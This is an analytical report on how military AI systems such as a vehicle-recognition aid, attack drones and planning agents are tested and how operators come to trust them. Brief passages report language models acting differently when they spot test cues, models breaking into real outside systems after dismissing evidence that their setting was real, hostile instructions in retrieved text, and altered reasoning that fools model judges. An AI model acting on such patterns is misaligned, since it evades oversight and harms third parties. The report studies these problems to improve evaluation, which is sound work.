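Driverless taxi companies released their cars on the basis of other evidence and collected the miles afterwards. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. By its own count, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence about serious crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, but it came years after the company started carrying passengers. Waymo uses a structured safety argument to decide whether a software release is safe enough to go into service, and later uses the crash record to check that process. The miles were also driven by a series of software releases, not one unchanged system.

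Armed forces can copy part of this. The vehicle aid could run for months beside analysts who work as usual and ignore its marks, and testers could compare the results. This would test the aid on many thousands of vehicles at little risk, as long as somebody can establish what each vehicle really was. With its weapon connected, an autonomous selector would produce evidence about wrong attacks only by making them, but it too could run with the weapon disconnected.

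### Shortcuts and what they assume

Prior evidence can reduce the number of new tests needed. In the Bayesian approach, testers express their existing beliefs about the error rate as a probability distribution and update it with each result. This gives a direct probability that the rate is below the limit, which confidence levels do not. Suppose an earlier version of the aid passed 2,000 tests without an error, and the testers judge that each counts as a tenth of a test of the new version, or 200 tests in total. If they otherwise treat every error rate as equally likely beforehand, ally A needs 98 new clean tests instead of 299, but ally B still needs 2,794.

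The discount of one tenth is an assumption, and Littlewood and Strigini find no accepted measure of similarity between programs that could justify it. They also show that failure-free running adds little to a weak starting belief. An observer who knows nothing about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000. Someone who needs an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must have had nearly that much confidence before testing began. A developer's good record helps only modestly. After ten successes in ten projects, the same reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%.

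A few difficult tests can replace many easy ones. Suppose long shadows confuse the aid, and one vehicle in a hundred stands in one. If testers can justify assuming that the aid errs at least ten times as often in long shadows as elsewhere, then 299 error-free tests in shadow let them conclude that the error rate is below 1% there and below 0.1% everywhere else. The overall rate is then below about 0.11%, almost ally B's limit, with a tenth of the usual number of tests. This saving depends entirely on the assumed factor of ten. Bridge builders can justify such assumptions because a beam that bears a heavy load will bear a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software engineers can, since programs tend to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under a measurable strain. A learned model that copes with long shadows may still fail in flat noon light. Without evidence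 of what makes an input difficult for the aid, testers can only guess at the factor of ten.

A second system adds less safety when both systems find the same cases hard. If two systems each err on 1% of civilian vehicles, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 10,000. Demonstrating the 1% rate takes 299 tests per system, while demonstrating 0.01% directly takes about 30,000. But a civilian truck under netting is hard for both systems. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors, the joint rate is 0.5%, fifty times the rate under independence. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, a second version helped much less than independence would predict.

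Formal proof needs no test sample, and the Department of Defense recommends it as a complement to physical tests. It cannot cover vehicle recognition, but engineers may be able to prove that the program around the aid never passes a mark to a weapon without two recorded confirmations. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around one failure per 100 million hours and judges that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. A small conventional program with a proven property can help meet that requirement, but the proof cannot ensure that the two confirmations were correct.

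The people or tools that produce proofs make mistakes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A proof also covers only a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. If that description leaves out a maintenance switch that bypasses the confirmations, the weapon can fire without them even though the proof is sound.

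### Whether the tests resemble use

Every number so far depends on testers drawing their vehicles from the population that the aid will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even ordinary software is reliable only relative to a particular environment, and in 1993 engineers had no method for using tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Waymo's enormous record is limited in the same way. The company states that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance.

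Suppose the vehicle aid completes ally B's 2,995 tests in summer, and one in ten of the civilian vehicles it later meets stands in snow. Its overall false-alarm rate will be nine tenths of its summer rate plus one tenth of its snow rate. The tests limit the summer contribution to less than 0.09 percentage points, but snow could still add as much as 10 percentage points, a hundred times what ally B allows. Even a million more summer tests would not lower that snow limit, while thirty tests in snow without a false alarm would bring it below one percentage point.

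## When test results hold in the field

Even if the vehicle aid's summer tests are sound, they may not justify flying it over snow. Engineers expose such gaps with an assurance case, which has three parts: a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing the system, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose ally A wants to fly the aid over a border valley next winter. Its claim is that the aid will wrongly mark fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles there. Its evidence is a June test in which the aid handled 299 civilian vehicles, some filmed and some simulated, without a false mark. The testers sampled fairly and did the arithmetic correctly. To get from June to winter, ally A still has to assume that:

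- the valley and the drone's camera resemble those in the test
- the enemy will not change how vehicles look
- the model will be the same one
- the simulated scenes contained everything that matters in real ones
- the aid behaves in service as it does under test.

If any of these assumptions is false, the claim can be false even though every number in the test report is correct.

### How the argument breaks

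A US Air Force targeting model that greatly overrated its own accuracy failed when the sensor changed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model's first images showed a single missile from an oblique angle, while the new sensor's images showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Driverless-car developers can respond to such a failure by collecting more pictures, but an armed force may have plenty of overhead images of a foreign missile and almost none from other angles.

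Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately looks for a model's weaknesses. In 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who explained that many image-recognition models struggle to identify a plane from above once it has tyres on it. Moore was more worried about how long it takes to retrain a model. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Testing a model on a random sample of aircraft therefore can't show how high its error rate could go when the enemy chooses what the model sees.

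When a system changes, earlier evidence about it can become obsolete, whether that evidence was good or bad, as a dispute over the HX-2 shows. The HX-2 is an attack drone that uses AI to find targets. Its German maker, Helsing (2026), reports hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. UNITED24 Media mentions a reported 17 hits in 17 launches at the German army's Munster training area, which would put the hit rate there above 84% at 95% confidence. In Ukraine, however, the drone reached its target in only 5 of 14 deployments, according to German defence ministry data reported by POLITICO. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reproduces the POLITICO report.

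Helsing answered that so few flights cannot establish a hit rate. The estimate is imprecise, since five hits in 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 61%. But if the deployments were independent, a drone with a 90% hit rate would do this badly in only about one of every 800,000 sets of 14. Shared bad weather would make a run of failures more likely, but the weather would then partly explain the low hit rate. POLITICO's report attributes most failures to technical problems such as unstable video, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* puts more weight on Russian jamming.

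Company representatives and defence officials also replied, according to Defence24, that the data described an earlier configuration. That may be true, but if an upgrade makes the old failures irrelevant, it also makes the old successes weaker evidence. Later results look better, with Army Recognition (2026) reporting 15 hits in 17 engagements by US soldiers in an exercise. The improvement may reflect a better drone, easier conditions or both, so nobody can simply pool these results with the Ukrainian figures.

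Simulations can omit something that matters. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor aircraft whose learned controller was trained in simulation with 40 to 50 data updates a second. Early real flights supplied only 10 to 20. When interceptions failed, the engineers could not tell whether the controller or the perception system was responsible. They took perception out of the test by having the aircraft chase a virtual target. The controller succeeded, so they could conclude that its training had carried over to real flight.

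The element missing from a test can also be a person. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed AI pilots that beat a human in simulated dogfights. It then put them into the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as saying that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers led test pilots to switch the AI off. The programme manager gave a milder account in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, reporting no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The two accounts are compatible, because an aircraft can fly safely and still do things that its pilot will not tolerate.

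The last assumption, that a system behaves the same way under test as in service, matters most for systems built on language models. A test scenario may contain giveaways, such as invented place names or unusually tidy reports. If a model responds to them by acting more cautiously, further tests with the same giveaways will only make testers more confident in the wrong conclusion. A model can also treat a real setting as a test. In a civilian case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Testers therefore need to know what cues a model had about its situation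 before they apply its results elsewhere.

### Why AI agents strain every assumption

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which sources to query and which tools to use, and it may delegate tasks to other agents. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines whether existing methods can test agents rigorously.

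Researchers screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, and also interviewed about a dozen experts. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and each assumption is less likely to hold for AI agents.

| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
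| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents devise new sequences of actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources while running, and retrieved text may contain hostile instructions |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed before deployment | The set can grow after approval |
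| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step shapes the next, so small early differences spread |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Accumulated memory changes behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Results for the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange text that they generate as they run, so some faults appear only in combination |
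| Supervisability | A human understands the system and has time to intervene | Opacity, adaptation and delegation reduce both understanding and time |

Richard and colleagues did not assess whether operators can supervise such systems. That would require experiments with human subjects, which their collection of testing practices does not cover. It would also require a stable baseline, because nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on an agent without knowing how well the agent performs.

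The study's conclusions about the other three groups come from reasoning about agents and test methods, not from trials of a command system. Secret programmes may also have solved problems that appear unsolved in public documents. The study therefore gives good reason to question whether test results will hold in the field, but it does not show that any particular fielded system is unreliable.

### A planning agent, step by step

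In one of the paper's five scenarios, an agent helps a headquarters plan a campaign. It receives an objective and produces possible courses of action over a long planning cycle. It assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three specialised subagents and combines their answers. It retains information from earlier sessions and revises its options without being asked when the enemy moves or the weather changes.

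Suppose testers give the agent one planning problem, and experienced officers judge its plan to be sound. Two staffs that later give it the same problem may get different plans, even if neither makes a mistake, because the agent can produce a range of plans and the officers judged only one. Testers therefore need to run the problem many times from the same starting memory. Even 18 sound plans out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

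Testers might also test the subagents separately. For example, the supply subagent assumes that a brigade will stay beside a railway until Thursday, the strike subagent assumes that the brigade will cross a river on Wednesday, and the collection subagent sends its drones to watch a third place. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the combined plan is impossible. In a human headquarters, staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to each other. The agent has taken over that coordination, so this check is lost unless someone replaces it.

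Three weeks later, the agent's memory contains an inference from the second day that a certain bridge is impassable. The software hasn't changed, so the usual procedures don't require a retest, but the agent now plans differently than it did in testing. It then moves its main effort from a port to an airfield. New intelligence may justify the change, or the agent may have misread the commander's intent, and the revised plan looks the same in both cases.

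### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim that such a system will work. They propose ten narrower claims that testers could gather evidence for as methods mature.

| Claim | How testers could gather evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and context | Sample scenarios from a declared range of conditions | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
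| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Review each step and tool call | Labelling is costly, and automated judges are unreliable |
| A checker tests high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | Write precise rules and block violations | Many goals are too vague to write as rules |
| Testers can tell changed behaviour from normal variation | Run the same task repeatedly from the same state | Good averages can hide local instability |
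| Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted | Log and replay runs, and alter the agent's memory | Logs show what happened, not what caused it |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Track which decisions each memory influenced | Harm can build up before every copy is corrected |
| Testers can measure and explain how a team of agents differs from its parts | Vary the team's structure and attack the whole team | Results cover only the scenarios tried |
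| Testers can observe and test what agents pass to each other | Distort messages and record who delegated what | Standard protocols are still emerging |
| Testers can trace failures to their origin and see how errors spread | Insert known faults | Checks can miss messages that are well formed but wrong |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals that arise in the team | Monitor for gradual changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

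Testing a team of agents as a whole can give very different results from testing its members separately. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that a combination of models can be unsafe even when each model tests as safe.

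Reviewing every step of a plan takes so much labour that developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues report that altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, can fool such a judge and raise its false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to flagging runs for closer review than to certifying a system.

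Even ten well-supported claims would not by themselves establish that a planning agent is reliable. Someone would still have to argue that together they cover everything that could go badly wrong.

### From a single approval to a continuing one

A programme can start by claiming only that the system works within its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which testers have approved it. For the vehicle aid, this might be one camera, altitudes of 800 to 1,500 metres, daylight and no snow. Driverless-car developers already declare such limits by road type, weather and speed. For a planning agent, the envelope might allow it to suggest supply routes but not targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey makes a practical case for narrow uses, where operators still have a fairly good idea of what the right answer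 should look like and can check the system's answer against it.

Runtime limits then enforce part of the envelope. A small conventional program checks the model's outputs before the system acts on them and blocks any that break a rule. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights in which a program of this kind kept the X-62A within safety limits and completed all 14 test points, including some where pilots deliberately tried to exceed the limits. A human flew the aircraft throughout, so the flights are evidence about the program but not about an AI pilot.

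Command decisions are harder to limit than an aircraft's pitch and roll. A program can enforce "no strike within 500 metres of a listed school" but not "respect the commander's intent", and even the school rule depends on the list being accurate. The Decoder writes that US investigators considered American forces likely responsible for a strike on a school, and that the LA Times linked the strike to failures in ageing databases. A limiter that used the same databases might have allowed the strike.

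Monitoring in service is meant to detect changes that neither the tests nor the rules anticipated. At ally A's limit, the vehicle aid marks about 29 of every 1,000 vehicles as military. If that number rises to 48, something has changed, but the cause can't be determined from the count alone. The number of military vehicles may have doubled from 20 to 40 per 1,000, in which case about four marks in five are correct, or snow may have tripled the false-alarm rate, in which case only about two in five are. An analyst can usually tell which by checking a few dozen marks against other sources. Checking marks will not reveal missed vehicles, however. At the original recall, only about one unmarked vehicle in 970 is military, so the analyst would have to check a great many unmarked vehicles to notice that recall had fallen.

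For an agent with memory, engineers can keep a frozen copy in its original state and replay a sample of live inputs through both the agent and the copy. Any difference beyond normal variation suggests that accumulated memory has changed the agent's behaviour. The copy has to stay frozen because a monitor whose baseline keeps updating can miss a slow decline.

Retesting triggers specify which changes suspend an approval. Obvious triggers are a new model version, a new sensor, an added subagent, a new enemy tactic, or monitored behaviour outside its usual range. Richard and colleagues list the threshold for behavioural change as one of the main unsolved problems. If a daily check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, it will take a working aid out of service about 18 days a year. A less sensitive check will leave a faulty aid in use for longer.

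Retesting also has to keep up with software updates. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 X-62A test flights. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates within hours or days and suggests training people in combat units to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers get advance approval for a defined range of modifications. Ally A could similarly approve in advance any retraining that only adds pictures of new camouflage, provided the new version passes a fixed set of tests. This would be faster than a full review, but the tests might miss a fault that the retraining introduced elsewhere.

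In staged fielding, a system starts in the role where its mistakes would do the least harm. The X-62A team flew defensive manoeuvres before it attempted nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The vehicle aid could first run alongside human analysts without showing them its output, then suggest which roads to film, and only later contribute to targeting. Success at one stage is evidence that the system will work at the next only to the extent that the two stages are alike. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries, so its dogfights cannot show how an AI pilot would handle them.

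Finally, every approval should state when its evidence expires and who is responsible for renewing it. Ally A might approve version 3 of the aid until 31 October or the first snow, whichever comes first, and name the officer who must then withdraw or retest it. Any calendar date is partly a guess about how fast conditions change. The Russian tyres could have invalidated a test overnight, so the date mainly guards against changes that no trigger caught. It also prevents a programme from continuing to use old evidence without renewing it.

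### Who bears the risk of learning in service

Collecting evidence in service exposes operators and nearby civilians to a system's failures. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes soldiers near Pokrovsk preparing an HX-2 drone while watching a detector for Russian drones. The motor failed to start at the first attempt, and after takeoff clouds made navigation so difficult that the crew aborted the mission. These faults would only have wasted an afternoon on a test range, but at the front each delay kept the crew exposed. Shanahan warns that if the United States fields AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, its forces will discover on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended.

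Supporters of early fielding reply that some faults will appear only in the field. No test range reproduces an enemy who changes his jamming every week, and soldiers who wait for a better-tested weapon have to fight with something else. Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, performed poorly at first. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that the company responded to feedback, and that the drone has since hit more than half of its targets in that sector. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using AI tools in command centres during real operations, partly so that software engineers get such feedback.

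The reply is persuasive about faults that the crew can see and has an interest in reporting. It is much weaker about harm to civilians, who have no say in the trial and no support chat with the manufacturer. A crew knows at once when a drone fails to launch, but if the drone destroys a farmer's truck that the aid had marked as military, the crew may record a hit. The HF-1's figure counts hits on chosen targets, not how many of those targets the crews had chosen correctly. Engineers who rely on such feedback could therefore make a weapon hit its targets more often without making it any better at telling a military truck from a civilian one. An accepting authority can leave some questions about launch failures and video links to be answered at the front. But before the aid influences any attack, the authority should demand evidence about false marks from the stage in which the aid runs unseen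 beside analysts.

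## Whether operators trust a system in line with the evidence

Once analysts can see the vehicle aid's marks, the outcome depends on how often the marks are right and how the analysts use them. Operators with calibrated trust avoid both automation bias (relying on a system more than its performance warrants) and algorithm aversion (relying on it less than is warranted).

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) divides automation bias into errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong alert or instruction. It describes an experiment in which 25 pilots in a flight simulator missed 55% of the automation's silent errors, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. When a false alarm indicated an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal.

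Operators need to know which marks to doubt, such as those on trucks in long shadows, because trusting the aid the right amount on average still leaves many errors. At ally A's limit, about ten of the aid's 29 marks are false. An operator who knew only this and rejected a random third of the marks would still pass on about seven false ones and would discard about six real military vehicles.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

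On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat this as a case of bias against automation. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

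The official inquiry supports the claim about altitude but not the claim about identification. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, so people had to do it. The crew therefore misidentified the aircraft themselves, rather than overruling a correct identification by Aegis, and then overlooked accurate data that might have made them doubt their judgment.

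Military aircraft answer electronic queries with codes, and the error began when an operator received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The operator had to adjust the query's range setting by hand to follow a target, so the code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had just left. A sailor then reported several times that the airliner was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the display in front of him. The captain had less than a minute to decide, during a gunfight with Iranian boats.

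The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another source of confusion. The captain asked about track 4474, the number he knew for the airliner, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet. He was told that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, and the chairman recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry's reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The chairman doubted that it had settled the captain's decision, while the general commanding US Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal.

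A second ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain concluded that it was an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. His excessive faith in Aegis contributed to the accident, as did the Vincennes crew's lack of attention to the system's data.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 launches by the US Army's Patriot missile defence system hit allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Konaev and colleagues, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile on 2 April. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had by then introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

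False alarms were likely over Iraq because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the war, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. But the crews had too little training in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles.

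Patriot and Aegis can perform much the same functions automatically, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute their different errors partly to differences between the Army and the Navy. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews remembered Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment might malfunction. In a 2017 CNAS study of Patriot, Army psychologist John Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

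*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), by contrast, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which long continuous operation made the system's tracking of missiles less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Training could not have helped the operators calibrate their trust, because they had never heard of the fault. The officer on the Vincennes did have access to the correct altitude, but the screens made it easy to miss.

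### What moves people to follow advice

Accident investigations don't measure how often people wrongly trust advice, because nobody investigates the cases that end without an accident. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds. In each round, they had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In about 89% of rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing them.

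Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised that rate by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was human or AI. The description mainly affected people whose general trust in AI was above the median. For those below the median, general attitudes to AI outweighed the description, so a good test report may do little to persuade operators who already distrust the technology. People who had failed every practice round were also more likely to change their answer after AI advice, doing so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

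Knowledge of AI had a less obvious effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Their model predicts that people change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little, which fades as they learn more. The estimate for the top rests on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing answers less often also does not in itself show better judgement. Stronger evidence that knowledge improves judgement comes from people who had done badly in practice. As their index score increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

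Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for differences between the nine countries but published no rate for any of them, so readers cannot tell from their results whether, for example, Chinese participants followed AI advice more readily than British ones.

### The cadets and the word "tested"

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

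| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

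The second and third rows combine human and AI advisers, whom neither the cadets nor the public treated very differently. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had passed extensive testing, while this made little difference to the public. The study's summary statistics give overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in its text, without explaining the difference. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures, but the absolute percentages are uncertain.

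Labelling an adviser "extensively tested" or still in testing changed how much cadets relied on its advice, but the label carried no information about accuracy. Chance decided whether each piece of advice was right, and both advisers were correct about half the time. The design therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' view that the cadets' response is a sign of well-calibrated trust.

The cadets could not have known this, and outside an experiment it makes sense to rely more on a tested system. But they were responding to a claim about testing, which leads to calibrated trust only if the claim is true. A vendor could get the same increase in reliance by displaying the claim without doing the tests. To measure calibration, researchers could give both labels to an aid that is right 95% of the time and to another that is right 66% of the time, then see whether operators' reliance came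 to depend on the aid's accuracy or its label as they gained experience.

The cadets' advantage over the public is clearer in the results on wrong advice. The table's figures of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for cadets understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because only about half of the AI's advice was wrong. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets.

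The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say that they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each had five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so only about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice. Advice that was right at random would have contradicted the first answer in half of those, or about 780. The published figures cover 1,592 rounds, so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The 45% and 44% figures probably exaggerate aversion, and they cannot show that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice.

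It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have more reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but AI background had no significant effect in the same analysis, so the study offers little evidence that AI education made the difference. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets volunteered in 2025 and earned a little course credit, while the public answered in 2022 from nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

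### What a survey can show about combat

An experiment like this can isolate the effect of a few words on people's choices, which an accident report cannot do because fear, rank, fatigue and recent intelligence all act on a crew at once. Such an experiment also measures behaviour instead of opinions. Cadets and the public had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. A commander who only asks operators whether they trust a system may learn little about how they will use it.

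The task leaves out much of what went wrong in the Gulf and in Iraq. Participants judged one aircraft at a time, with no superior waiting for an answer and no missile on its way. They had not used the adviser long enough to become complacent or suspicious. They also could not commit errors of omission, because they could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the Vincennes crew's failure to use the correct altitude shown on a screen.

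Cadets are not yet operators, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the work with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. Experiments with teams would be particularly useful, because on the Vincennes a wrong report came to seem more credible as it passed from one person to the next.

### How armed forces can build calibrated trust

The most direct way to align operators' trust with the evidence is to train them on the system's failures. Konaev and colleagues report that people often begin with high expectations of an intelligent system and then, after its first mistake, trust it less than its reliability warrants. Operators who have already seen typical mistakes should be less surprised. But the evidence on training is mixed. Training can reduce complacency by teaching people how reliable a system is, but it can also increase over-reliance by making the system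 familiar. The content of the training probably matters more than the hours. Trainees on the vehicle aid should see false marks on trucks in shadow. They should also see correct marks that look wrong, because otherwise they may learn to reject whatever surprises them.

A display can help by showing how certain the system is. In one series of military studies, participants worked with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad. They understood it best when it displayed its intentions, its reasons and the likely outcome, but adding its uncertainty did not increase their trust further. Other studies cited by Konaev and colleagues found that showing uncertainty improved both trust and joint performance. The benefit depends on accurate figures. An operator would have been better off without the Air Force targeting model's inflated scores. Testers therefore need to check the scores as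 well as the marks. About 90% of the marks that the aid displays as 90% certain should be correct.

Operators also need practice with the version they will use. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing added software to the 737 MAX to prevent stalls but did not explain the change adequately to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people, and investigators found that the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. Retraining a learned model creates a similar risk even when the screen looks the same. If version 3 of the vehicle aid handles shadows better than version 2 but snow worse, an operator used to version 2 will doubt its marks too much in shadows and too little in snow. Release notes should therefore list which mistakes have become more or less common, and operators should see examples in a short exercise.

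In staged fielding, a system should gain authority only as evidence accumulates about both the system and its operators. More authority can mean that operators should intervene less. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can, so the Navy's manual tells them to monitor the launch closely but stay out of the loop. In this case, calibrated trust means leaving the controls alone. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that crews repeat constantly under similar conditions, unlike most decisions about targets.

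Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security unless testing, doctrine and training prepare that person for the role. Armed forces have an advantage over most companies because they can order their users to train. A carmaker that sends out a software update, for example, cannot make drivers read the summary.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA combined several of these methods when it tested AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Gaining pilots' trust was one of the programme's aims from the start, and Balis and O'Neill note that DARPA also sought objective ways to measure that trust during dogfights. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first flights in which AI fought a human-piloted F-16 at close range.

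The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Two pilots in the cockpit monitored the systems and switched between AI agents to compare them. Officials declined to say how often the AI had won. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the flights were meant to demonstrate safe testing in a dangerous setting. The results therefore provide evidence about how to test an AI pilot but little about how well it fights.

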